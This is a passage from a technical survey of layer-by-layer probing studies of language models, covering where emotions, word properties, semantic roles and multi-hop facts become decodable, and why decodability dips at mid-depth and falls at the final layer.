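A model can represent simple emotions well and still misjudge what a character feels. Maheswaran and Desarkar tested this with 200 scenarios from the EmoBench benchmark, which can involve several people and feelings that are mixed or change. The model chooses one person's emotion from six options, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

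| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, with the cause given first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.5% | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.5% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 25.0% | 22.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 45.5% | 63.5% |

Only Llama-3.1-8B gained much from reasoning. Giving the models the cause of the emotion helped all but the smallest. Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that models have representations of emotion but can't always reason with them.

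That conclusion needs evidence from a probe trained on these scenarios, and the study didn't include one. The hidden states may not contain the character's emotion, in which case the problem is in the representation, not the reasoning. Some errors also have nothing to do with recognising emotions, since Llama-3.1-8B still chose the wrong option in 14% to 19% of cases when the prompt stated the correct emotion.

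### Early peaks that don't carry over

In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) studied jealousy in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They used 200 pairs of short scenes for jealousy and 200 for each of its supposed causes. The scenes in each pair differed in one respect. In one pair, the narrator sings badly at a talent show, and the next singer either excels or also fails. After each scene, they asked the model to rate jealousy or the cause being tested.

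At every layer, Shou and Guan subtracted the average vector of the "low" scenes from that of the "high" scenes, then checked how often this direction ranked the two scenes of a new pair correctly. Accuracy fluctuated in the early layers and settled near 100% in the middle and late ones. As with Tak and colleagues, the late scores are partly due to selection, because Shou and Guan kept only pairs that the model rated correctly.

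In two Gemma models, some features also had high accuracy in very early layers. The directions from these layers performed poorly when Shou and Guan applied them to later layers, though the paper gives no figures for this test. They suggest that the early peaks may reflect surface properties of the text, such as sentence length, rather than its meaning.

The same result could occur if the model keeps the information but stores it in a different direction. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a direction $w$ from layer 3 gives at layer 20

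$$w\cdot x^{20} = w\cdot x^{3} + w\cdot(x^{20}-x^{3}).$$

The first term separates the scenes exactly as it did at layer 3. The direction stops separating them at layer 20 only if the second term, which comes from the layers in between, cancels the first or varies enough to obscure it. This can happen as easily with jealousy as with sentence length. The later layers may have written a clearer version of the same information in another direction.

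Successful transfer wouldn't settle the question either, since a model could represent sentence length along the same direction in every layer. A better test would apply the direction at the early layer to scenes with different wording and matched lengths. If it still ranked them correctly, sentence length couldn't be the reason.

Maheswaran and Desarkar extracted a direction for each emotion from each of several datasets and compared the directions at the same layer. In Gemma-2-9B, directions for the same emotion had little in common in the early layers and sometimes pointed in opposite ways, but they became similar from the middle layers onward. This fits the view that early directions depend on features of a particular dataset. But the study covered basic emotions in a different Gemma model, so it doesn't explain the early peaks for jealousy.

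### Why the studies name different layers

Most of the studies have a long stretch of layers with nearly equal scores, and the layer they name is one point on it:

| Study | Model and texts | What the probe reads | Layers with similar scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollepally and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, situations | average of all tokens | 8 to 17 of 28 |
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, SST-2 reviews | average, maximum and minimum | at least 4 and 15 of 32 |
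| Tak and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B, events | last token, after "Answer:" | about 10 to 16 of 16 |
| Zhang and Zhong | Llama 3.2 3B, Reddit texts | last token | 14 to 28 of 28 |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3 4B, Reddit texts | last token | 27 to 36 of 36 |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B, tweets only | last token | 4 to 11 of 32 |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B, tweets with a question | last token | 23 to 32 of 32 |

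The plateau usually includes the middle of the network or begins just after it. Qwen3-4B and the tweets are exceptions, although the score for tweets at layer 16 is only 3 points below its peak when no question is included.

The layer where the plateau begins depends partly on whether the probe uses all the tokens or only the last one. The prompt affects how long the information stays at the last position. The model matters too, since Llama and Qwen peaked at different depths on the same Reddit texts.

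The choice of classifier can shift the whole curve up or down. Two studies probed the last token of the same set of tweets in Llama-3.1-8B without an instruction, and both found an early peak. Di Palma and colleagues tuned several kinds of classifier and got a peak of 0.69 with the best one, a linear support vector machine. Maheswaran and Desarkar used logistic regression with fixed settings and got a peak of 0.57. This 12-point difference between two linear probes is larger than the 9 points that 11 blocks added in the ten-emotion study.

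How much emotion information the embedding layer appears to hold also depends on the measure. Bollepally and colleagues also calculated how far apart the average vectors of the emotions lie relative to the spread within each emotion. This ratio tripled from 0.028 at the embedding layer to 0.086 at layer 13, so by this measure most of the separation between emotions arises inside the network. However, the accuracy of a linear probe rose only from 54.5% at the embedding layer to 63.6% at layer 11, which means that most of what the probe can use is present before the first block.

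## Which properties need more layers

Many layer-by-layer studies assume that if one property peaks later than another under the same kind of probe, it needs more layers. Suppose a probe for how common a word is scores highest at layer 5 of a model, and the same kind of probe for how pleasant the word is scores highest at layer 15. On that assumption, pleasantness takes more processing.

The conclusion follows only if the gap comes from the model's processing rather than from the datasets or the measure. It also assumes that the model computes each property as early as it can. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because the loss depends only on the final output. A model could do a one-block computation in block 3 or in block 20. If a property is readable at layer 15, then 15 blocks are enough to compute it, but fewer might also be enough.

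### The pipeline in BERT

A study of BERT by Tenney and colleagues popularized the argument. Older language software often worked as a pipeline, in which one program labelled parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. Tenney and colleagues probed BERT for eight tasks of this kind. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

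On average, the tasks followed the traditional order: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The order was much the same in the 12-block and 24-block versions. The same year, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reported a similar progression in BERT from surface features to semantic ones.

Some tasks had no clear place in this order. For types of named entity, such as person or organisation, BERT resolved many examples in layer 1, but scores kept improving in higher layers. Finer semantic properties improved gradually across nearly all layers. The probe already labelled 89% of parts of speech correctly at layer 0, so that task's early place in the order reflects only the remaining 11%.

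Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, then as an organisation (the sports team) once they had identified it as the one being "smoked", or beaten. Identifying roles, supposedly the later step, seems to have helped with labelling entities, although the order of the predictions doesn't prove that it did.

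Later work revised this account. Kunz and Kuhlmann measured gains and found that most of the improvement on syntactic tasks came in the first three layers, even when the scores peaked much later. Tikhomirova and Wulff point out that the evidence for a steady progression comes mainly from encoders, while studies of decoders have tended to find semantic peaks in the middle layers. They suggest that each pattern may be correct for its own type of model.

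### Fifty-eight properties of words

Tikhomirova and Wulff's own study covers many more properties and models. Its 58 properties include a word's frequency, the age at which people learn it, its sensory and bodily associations, its valence and how quickly people recognise it. The data cover 9,966 English words. Each probe is a linear regression fitted and tested on a random 4,000 of them. Five of the models are encoders with 24 blocks, such as BERT-large, and five are decoders with 24 to 64 blocks, such as Qwen3-32B.

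They obtained each word's vector in three ways:

| Method | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| Isolated | the word alone |
| Template | "What is the meaning of the word ...?" |
| Averaged | 50 web sentences containing the word, with the word's vectors averaged |

Context raised the median selectivity by 0.112, and every property improved. The embedding table doesn't depend on context, so this advantage must come mostly from the layers. The averaged sentences worked best, but the template came close. Since the template gives no clue to what a particular word means, much of the benefit probably doesn't come from resolving ambiguity. Isolated words are rare in the models' training data, so the models may process them less well.

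Tikhomirova and Wulff measured each property's depth as the centre of mass of its selectivity across the layers. With averaged sentences, frequency and similar properties had early centres, while valence, concreteness and social relevance had later ones. They ranked the properties by depth in each model and correlated the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was above 0.30 for every pair of models and above 0.70 for some pairs of the same type (both encoders or both decoders). The rankings still agreed when they removed the 16 measures of frequency and semantic diversity. Agreement was weaker for isolated words, which also peaked later, so how a word is read affects both the apparent depth of its properties and their ranking.

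A correlation of 0.30 is modest, but agreement across ten models is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. The order is harder to interpret. Tokenisers split rare words more often than common ones, so layer 0 already contains a clue to frequency. Information about individual words also tends to fade with depth. If this makes frequency harder to read in the late layers, its centre of mass moves towards the input, even if frequency became readable no earlier than valence.

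A property can have a late centre of mass and still be present in the embedding table. Grindrod and Grindrod found evidence of both valence and concreteness in RoBERTa-base's table. The layers may be making these properties easier to decode rather than computing them from scratch.

### Concept depth

In 2024, Jin and colleagues put the argument in a more general form under the name "concept depth": the more complex a concept, the deeper the layers a model needs to represent it. They tested nine Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen models on nine tasks with two possible answers. To rate the difficulty of each task, they also asked three chat models to answer the questions directly. These are the probe accuracies for seven of the tasks in the 40-block LLaMA-2-13B:

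| Task | Chat models | First block | 25% depth | 50% depth | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb: is the film review positive? | 0.938 | 0.732 | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.946 |
| Cities: is the city in this country? | 0.920 | 0.481 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| HateEval: is the tweet hateful? | 0.764 | 0.719 | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.835 |
| CounterFact: is the statement true? | 0.713 | 0.486 | 0.763 | 0.812 | 0.760 |
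| StrategyQA: questions needing several facts | 0.697 | 0.567 | 0.676 | 0.763 | 0.693 |
| CommonClaim: is it commonly known to be true? | 0.649 | 0.741 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Coinflip: is the coin still heads up? | 0.592 | 0.475 | 0.530 | 0.825 | 0.645 |

Probes succeed at different depths on different tasks, but the link between depth and difficulty is partly circular. Jin and colleagues classify a task as easy if probes succeed on it in the early or middle layers, so easy tasks can't peak late. The chat models' accuracy is a more independent measure of difficulty, and it doesn't always match this classification. CommonClaim is the second hardest task for the chat models, but Jin and colleagues count it among the easy tasks, on which probes succeed in shallow layers.

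The probe's early accuracy on CommonClaim is probably misleading. Its F1 score at the first block is only 0.034, which suggests that it gives nearly every statement the more common label. By the middle of the network, accuracy has risen by less than two points but F1 has reached 0.515, so the task needs more layers when measured by F1.

Coinflip is more informative because we can work out what it requires. Several people each either flip a coin or leave it alone, so the answer depends on whether the number of flips is even. Suppose there are four people, as in the published examples, and each flips with probability one half. Of the 16 possible sequences, 1 has no flips, 4 have one, 6 have two, 4 have three and 1 has four. A linear probe given only the number of flips can do no better than answering "no" for zero or one and "yes" for two or more, which is right for $4+6+1=11$ sequences, or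 69%.

Gemma-7B scores 0.690 at the first block, where Jin and colleagues read the vector after attention but before the MLP. Counting alone may be enough to reach that score. LLaMA-2-13B's 0.825 at half depth seems to require more than counting, although with only 500 examples the scores are uncertain by several points. An MLP with a few hidden units could turn the count into the right answer, so one or two blocks should be enough in principle. But LLaMA-2-13B is still near chance after ten blocks, so a model can solve a task at a much greater depth than the task requires.

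### Where a direction settles

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, ranks 17 concepts by a different measure, the "handoff" layer. For each concept, 14 language models wrote about 250 pairs of passages, one expressing the concept and one on the same topic without it. At every layer, Henry averages the last-token vectors for each group and computes the direction from the average without the concept to the average with it. The distance between the averages, relative to the spread within the groups, gives a separation curve across the layers. The curve's low points divide the network into segments, each containing one peak. Henry scores each segment on a combination of its peak's prominence, its width and how coherent the direction is. The handoff is the first layer after the highest-scoring segment.

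The handoff therefore marks the end of a stretch of layers where separation peaks. A probe may be able to read the concept long before then. These are some of the depths across 23 models, as fractions of the number of blocks:

| Concept | Mean | Median | Median minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.629 | 0.607 | −0.022 |
| Plurality | 0.717 | 0.750 | 0.033 |
| Sentiment | 0.717 | 0.833 | 0.116 |
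| Moral valence | 0.728 | 0.917 | 0.189 |
| Negation | 0.814 | 0.958 | 0.144 |
| Temporal order | 0.874 | 0.962 | 0.088 |
| Certainty | 0.895 | 0.964 | 0.069 |
| Threat severity | 0.911 | 0.962 | 0.051 |

By mean handoff depth, sentiment settles before negation and negation before temporal order, which fits the idea that relations between events need more processing. The medians are much closer together, and they show what drives the ranking. For certainty, temporal order and threat severity, the median handoff is at the last layer. These medians are 0.964 or 0.962 rather than 1 because Henry numbers the blocks from zero, so the last block has a depth of $27/28 = 0.964$ in a 28-block model and $25/26 = 0.962$ in a 26-block model.

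This is partly a result of the method. The final segment has no low point after it, so Henry sets its handoff to the last layer. The differences between the means therefore depend largely on how many models have their highest-scoring segment at the end of the network. For moral valence, at least half the models have a handoff at 0.917 or later, but some early handoffs lower the mean to 0.728.

The ranking is unstable in other ways too. When Henry divided the passages into two halves and located the handoff separately in each, the layer was the same in both halves in only 55.2% of cases. A companion paper that ranks the concepts by their peak puts exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data) deepest, but exfiltration is only 12th of 17 when ranked by handoff. For three concepts, moral valence, causation and deception, human raters also found that many of the contrasting passages expressed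 the opposite of the concept instead of leaving it out. This evidence therefore doesn't support a statement as precise as "negation settles at 81% of depth".

### Who did what to whom

Properties of a whole clause should need more processing than properties of a word, but some become readable almost at once. Liu and Wu (2026), in *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, studied four sentence patterns:

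| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Resultative | She painted the wall red |
| Caused motion | He pushed the cart into the garage |
| Ditransitive | She gave him a book |
| "Way" construction | He fought his way to the top |

One study took 200 sentences of each of four types from fiction and trained linear probes to identify a sentence's type from the vectors of several words and of CLS in the 12-block BERT-base. The accuracy of all the probes was close to chance (25%) at layer 1, rose above 90% at layer 2, and stayed there. A separate measure of how far apart the four groups of CLS vectors lie peaked at layer 4. Whether the property emerges at layer 2 or layer 4 therefore depends on which measure is used.

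The near-chance score at layer 1 is hard to explain for some of the probes. In the "way" construction, the object is always the word "way". A probe that reads the object could recognise those sentences from the embedding alone and guess among the other three types, for an accuracy of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 50\%.$$

Verbs such as "give" also point to the ditransitive pattern without any context, so the layer 1 scores may contain an error, and the true rise is probably less abrupt. The high score at layer 2 is more plausible, but reaching it may not require much grammar. Each pattern tends to contain a telltale word, such as "way", a preposition of movement or an adjective after the object, and attention can copy information about that word to other positions in a single step.

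Semantic roles are a stricter test because the words alone don't determine them. "The dog bit the child" and "The child bit the dog" have the same tokens but assign the roles differently. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, gave decoders a question such as "Who took a walk?" followed by a sentence, and trained probes to mark where the answer starts and ends in that sentence.

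In four small models trained for the study, the embedding layer scored about 10 F1 points below the blocks. Not all of this gap reflects knowledge of roles. In a strict control on the largest model, only the probe and the vector of the token separating question from sentence were trained. The F1 score was 31.6 with pre-trained blocks and 28.0 with blocks that had random weights, so pre-training accounted for only 3.6 points. The task is also awkward for a decoder, because the answer can come before the verb.

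The best layer for this semantic-role task varied widely between models. It was at 17%, 33% and 42% of depth in three sizes of Pythia, and at 92% and 71% in two sizes of GPT-2. Pythia-160M and the smaller GPT-2 both have 12 blocks, yet their best layers were at 33% and 92%. If semantic roles needed a fixed amount of processing, models of the same depth shouldn't differ this much.

### Recalling one fact to find another

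The argument for needing more layers is strongest when one step supplies the input for the next. For example, to complete "The currency of the country whose capital is Ouagadougou is" step by step, a model must first find the country, Burkina Faso, which researchers call the bridge, and then look up its currency.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested whether models follow this order in GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used questions with two to four steps, and looked at cases where the model answered both the full question and each separate step correctly. To read a hidden state, they used a method called Patchscopes, which copies the state into a different prompt and lets the model put its content into words. They recorded the earliest layer at which the model named each entity. These are the averages for the first bridge, read at the last token of the subject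 ("Ouagadougou"), and for the answer, read at the last token of the question:

| Model | Steps | First bridge, at the subject | Answer, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In two-step questions, the bridge appears before the answer, by about 4 layers in GPT-J and 5.5 in Llama 3, as the argument predicts. In four-step questions, the answer appears before the first bridge in Llama 3. Even some two-step results don't follow the predicted order when both entities are read at the same position. At the subject in GPT-J, the answer appears at layer 3.81 on average and the bridge at 4.35. At the end of the question in Llama 3, the answer appears at 10.11 and the bridge at 11.81.

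Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the early layers retrieve many facts associated with the words in the question, including some that belong to later steps, and deeper attention layers select among them. "Ouagadougou" may bring up the CFA franc directly, because the two often appear in the same texts. Some of the very early answers may also be guesses, since naming a common continent or language when a question asks for one will sometimes be right without any bridge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Patchscopes is noisy in the early layers, although Llama 3's reversal on four-step questions remained after they filtered the outputs.

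Other experiments change the number of layers available for the second step. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Biran and others, in which copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones, so that they passed through more layers than usual, improved performance on two-step questions. The improvement implies that some failures occur because the model finds the bridge (the answer to the first step) too late to use it. Unlike a probe's peak, this is direct evidence that a task needs more layers than the model had left.

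Models also face obstacles other than depth. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that higher layers often fail to use a correctly retrieved bridge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a related failure with facts given in the prompt. The prompt stated three people's birth years, then said which of them was born in the same year as each of three other people. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, none of the study's 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens, reliably did better than guessing among three options.

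### Other reasons for a later peak

Differences between datasets can produce an order even when the model processes two properties at the same depth. Suppose someone flips a share $q$ of the labels in a task with two classes, but the probe still learns the correct rule. A layer with a true accuracy of $s$ then appears to score

$$s' = q + (1-2q)\,s.$$

Label noise shrinks the differences in accuracy between layers, though the best layer stays the same on average. If the best layer's true accuracy is 0.92, an earlier layer with 0.86 falls short of 95% of the best, which is 0.874. With 20% of the labels flipped, the best layer's measured accuracy becomes 0.752 and the earlier layer's becomes 0.716, just above the new threshold of 0.714. A property with noisier labels can therefore seem to emerge earlier.

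The mix of easy and hard examples also affects how many layers a task appears to need. For example, a model might resolve relations between neighbouring words at layer 2 and relations between distant words at layer 10, whatever the task. The average layer would then be 3.6 for a task where 80% of the examples involve neighbouring words, and 6.8 for a task where 40% do. The second task appears to need more layers only because more of its examples involve distant words. A fair comparison would match the examples for distance and for how often the word alone gives the answer.

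Correlated properties can seem to emerge together even when the model represents only one of them. For example, people tend to learn common words early and recognise them quickly, so a probe for the age at which people learn a word may mostly be detecting the word's frequency. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that they can't fully separate such properties. Conditional probing with frequency as the baseline could help separate them.

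The order that best withstands these objections puts properties a single token supplies before properties that depend on how words combine. No probe on the mean of the input embeddings can recover who bit whom, so a model needs at least one block for that, whatever the dataset. Tenney and colleagues' order describes averages in BERT, and the order from frequency to valence is a moderate tendency shared by ten models, but neither establishes how many layers a property needs. For two-step recall, the gap between the layers where the bridge entity appears at the subject and where the answer appears at the last token is evidence that models resolve the bridge first, but the reversals on longer questions show that they don't always do so.

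## Why decodability dips in the middle and falls at the end

Several studies have found that information about individual words partly returns in the later layers, that some scores for meaning drop halfway through the network, and that the final layer is seldom the best place to read meaning. These findings contradict the idea that a transformer's layers gradually turn wording into meaning, although the falling accuracy for lemmas fits it. If that idea were right, the last layer should hold the clearest representation of what a text means.

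### Similar wording, different meaning

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether a layer places texts together because they mean the same or because they share words. Each test uses three sentences:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Anchor ($a$) | A motorcycle is parked inside of a building. |
| Paraphrase ($p$) | The building contains the parked motorcycle. |
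| Look-alike ($d$) | A motorcycle is parked outside of a building. |

They turned each sentence into one vector per layer, scaled it to length one and measured the distances $D_l$ between the vectors. A layer succeeds on a triplet if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the look-alike. Over $N$ triplets, the success rate is

$$\text{SR}_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,p,d)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,D_l(a,p) < \min\{D_l(a,d),\, D_l(p,d)\}\,\big],$$

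where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the distances at some layer are 0.5 between anchor and paraphrase, 0.2 between anchor and look-alike, and 0.6 between paraphrase and look-alike. The layer fails, because the two sentences that differ only in "inside" and "outside" are the closest pair. If the distances were random, a layer would succeed on a third of the triplets.

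The models were Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with and without instruction tuning, and two embedding models, which are trained to give similar texts similar vectors. On 4,752 triplets of image captions like the one above, wording influenced the distances at every depth. Success rates improved in the later layers, but failures remained common. The embedding models were almost perfect on a second dataset, in which the look-alike names a different person or place. On the captions, they did best when the main object changed and struggled when only an attribute or relation changed, as with the motorcycle.

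This influence also affects tools built on such vectors. BERTScore, a common measure of summary quality, compares texts using the vectors from one layer of a language model. Rizwan and colleagues had a model write decoys that reused a document's words but were about something else. For 64% of 500 documents, the decoy's BERTScore was at least as high as the real summary's.

A layer that fails on a triplet may still contain information about the difference in meaning. The distance depends on every direction in the vector space, and most of them reflect the words the sentences share. A linear probe could use only the direction that separates "inside" from "outside".

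### The dip at mid-depth

To measure how well a token's identity can be decoded, Rizwan and colleagues trained a linear map at each layer from the token's vector back to its row in the embedding table. The maps identified tokens well in the early layers and worst around the middle. Accuracy partly recovered after that, then declined again near the end. In Gemma-2-2B, lemma accuracy had also been lower halfway through the network than three quarters of the way through.

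If the middle layers were exchanging words for meaning, scores for meaning should rise where token identity fades. Rizwan and colleagues checked this with tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which tests how useful a text's vector is for purposes such as search and classification:

| Task | Change with depth |
|---|---|
| Classifying texts | rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
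| Deciding whether two texts match | rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
| Finding relevant documents (retrieval) | rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | rises, dips in the middle, recovers |
| Grouping texts by topic (clustering) | mostly rises, with a lot of noise |
| Reordering a list of search results (reranking) | hardly changes |

The dip occurs at about 40% to 60% of depth. It is milder in the embedding models, whose scores level off or rise slowly there before climbing steeply. Scores from a linear probe for word senses, such as the two meanings of "film", also dipped in the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B. Most models scored highest in the last few layers, though not always in the very last.

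### Entropy and the strongest layers

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about the middle layers. They tested every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around mid-depth. Picking the best layer inflates the gap slightly, but that is unlikely to explain a 16% improvement.

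They connected this result with a measure of how widely a layer's vectors spread out. Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row for each token's vector in a prompt, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along one direction. Dividing by their sum gives shares $p_i$, and the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}.$$

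If 100 tokens have vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, every share is 0.01 and the entropy is $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. If all the vectors point the same way, the entropy is 0.

In Pythia, entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and rises again towards the end. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports the same high-low-high pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as compression, in which the model discards irrelevant detail, and suggest that this is why the middle layers do well.

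Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found a simpler cause for most of the drop. Decoders usually place a special token at the beginning of the text. In the middle layers of the six models they plotted, the vector of this token becomes hundreds or thousands of times longer than the others. If $M$ is its squared length and $R$ is the sum of the other squared lengths, the largest share is at least

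$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}.$$

In the example with 100 tokens, making the first vector 100 times longer raises its share to 99% and cuts the entropy from 6.6 bits to 0.14. The other 99 vectors haven't changed, so they hold as much information as before.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed this in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first block's MLP adds to the beginning token. The token's vector then stayed about as long as the other tokens' vectors, and entropy stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. They argue that compression helps the middle layers represent meaning, but this experiment didn't measure whether task scores changed along with the entropy.

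Low entropy also doesn't reliably go with good or bad scores. BERT's entropy stays high throughout, yet Skean and colleagues found that its intermediate layers beat its last one too. Rizwan and colleagues tested one embedding model that lets every token attend to every other. Its entropy hardly changes with depth, but its scores follow the same pattern in the middle as the other models' scores.

### Intrinsic dimension

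The middle layers can look compressed by one measure and unusually rich by another. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues measured intrinsic dimension in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024). Intrinsic dimension is roughly the number of independent coordinates needed to describe where the vectors lie. A sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when it is crumpled in three-dimensional space.

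One can estimate it from distances between neighbours. In $D$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^D$, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going $2^{1/D}$ times as far. If $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, then

$$D \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln (r_{2k}/r_k)}.$$

A ratio of 1.41 implies about 2 dimensions, and a ratio of 1.07 implies about 10. Cheng and colleagues used a statistical version of this idea on the last-token vectors of 20-word passages in five decoders, each with 32 blocks and a width of 4,096. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens, but it peaked clearly, roughly from layers 7 to 20 in most of the models and from layers 17 to 23 in OPT. The peak disappeared when they shuffled the words or used an untrained model, so it depends on a trained model processing meaningful text.

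This is compatible with the drop in entropy. Skean and colleagues compare the tokens within one prompt, including the beginning token, whose vector is very long, while Cheng and colleagues compare the last tokens of thousands of passages. A layer can have one dominant vector in every prompt while the last-token vectors of different prompts point in many directions.

Cheng and colleagues then trained small non-linear probes on the same models and found the dip for words but not for meaning. Around the peak, the probes became worse at identifying which words a sentence contained, then partly recovered in later layers, as in the token-identity test. Probes for grammar and meaning, such as whether a sentence is coherent, reached their highest accuracy within the peak and then stayed about level. Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews did the same.

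The peak also coincides with the layers that best predict human brain activity. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024), a layer's intrinsic dimension correlated at 0.85 with how well its vectors predicted brain scans of people listening to language.

### Can the middle be both best and worst?

These are the depths at which each study found the highest scores for meaning:

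| Study | Models | Tests | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | decoders, BERT, Mamba | 32 MTEB tasks | often around 50% |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | larger decoders | the same 32 tasks | 25% to 75% |
| Cheng and colleagues | five decoders | probes for grammar, meaning and sentiment | from the peak in dimension onward |
| Rizwan and colleagues | decoders and embedding models | 15 or so MTEB tasks | last few layers |

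Part of the disagreement comes from what "middle" means. In a 32-block model, 25% to 75% of depth covers layers 8 to 24, while the dip covers about layers 13 to 19. A model that peaks at layer 10 or 22 and dips at layer 16 would fit both descriptions. Skean and colleagues also compared intermediate layers with the final layer, which can be worse than a layer in the dip even if the layers just before it are better than those in the dip.

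The choice of tasks explains less. Ten of the 32 tasks that Skean and colleagues used involve clustering or reranking, and Rizwan and colleagues found no dip for those either. The other 22 are of kinds for which Rizwan's group did find one, although Skean and colleagues didn't include retrieval.

The type of model matters for the late peak. Developers train embedding models on the vectors they output, so one would expect these models to do well near the end. But Rizwan and colleagues also found late peaks in the ordinary versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Differences in definition can't explain why Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead found that scores in ordinary decoders fell by 10% to 20% outside the middle range.

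The way of combining tokens may account for part of the dip. For ordinary models, Rizwan and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens. Suppose the average includes the beginning token, with a long vector $B$ that is the same for every text, and let $S$ be the sum of the other vectors. After scaling to length one, the distance between two texts is roughly

$$D_l(x,y) \approx \frac{\lVert S_x - S_y\rVert}{\lVert B\rVert},$$

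ignoring any difference along $B$ itself. The layer is then comparing sums instead of averages, and sums depend on length. The motorcycle sentence and its look-alike both have eight words, but the paraphrase has six, so the paraphrase would seem further away in exactly the layers where $B$ is longest. Repeating the test without the beginning token would show how much this matters. The success rates offer some support, because with the last token's vector they mostly level off in the middle instead of dipping. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though, since the probes for token identity and word senses read single tokens and also dip.

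Even with averaged tokens, not every property dips. In the ten-emotion study by Bollepally and colleagues, decodability plateaus from layer 8 to layer 17 of 28, which includes all the layers where the dip is supposed to occur. The evidence that words become harder to identify around the middle layers is fairly strong, because two different tests found it in different models. The evidence that meaning also becomes harder to decode there is limited to certain tasks and ways of reading the vectors.

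### Features tied to particular tokens

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) provides another way to study how information about words fades and returns, using model weights. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature has one direction that determines when it becomes active and another that it adds to the vector. Liu and Deng compared the first direction with the input embedding table and the second with the output matrix. Neither comparison requires running the model on text.

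They counted a feature as tied to particular tokens if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and embeddings and a few tokens dominated its scores. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" among its top tokens. In both Gemma-2 models, these features were common in the early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. On average, about a quarter of all features met the criteria, though that share depends on the thresholds chosen.

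Gemma-2 uses the same embedding table for input and output, so the two comparisons give similar results. Llama 3.1 8B has separate tables, and its results differ. Features that recognise input tokens are very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the network, while features that promote output tokens are almost absent at the start and make up more than half of the total in the final layer. Llama's late features therefore mostly relate to the token the model may output next, rather than marking a return to the input tokens.

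This can't fully explain why probe performance recovers in the later layers in the studies by Rizwan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues, because those probes test for words in the input. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model restores information about concrete words to its vectors as it prepares its output.

The middle layers have fewer features tied to tokens, but some of what they represent may be instructions for moving information rather than abstract meanings. Liu and Deng found that features in these layers interact most strongly with the next layer's attention. Switching off the features they had identified from the weights as specialised for this changed the next layer's attention far more than switching off comparable features.

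### Why the final layer is a poor place to read meaning

In a decoder, the last block's output goes only to the output matrix, and no later attention step reads it. The model can pass along what an earlier sentence meant through the earlier layers when later words depend on it. Training therefore optimizes the final vector to predict the next token and doesn't directly reward keeping other information easy to decode.

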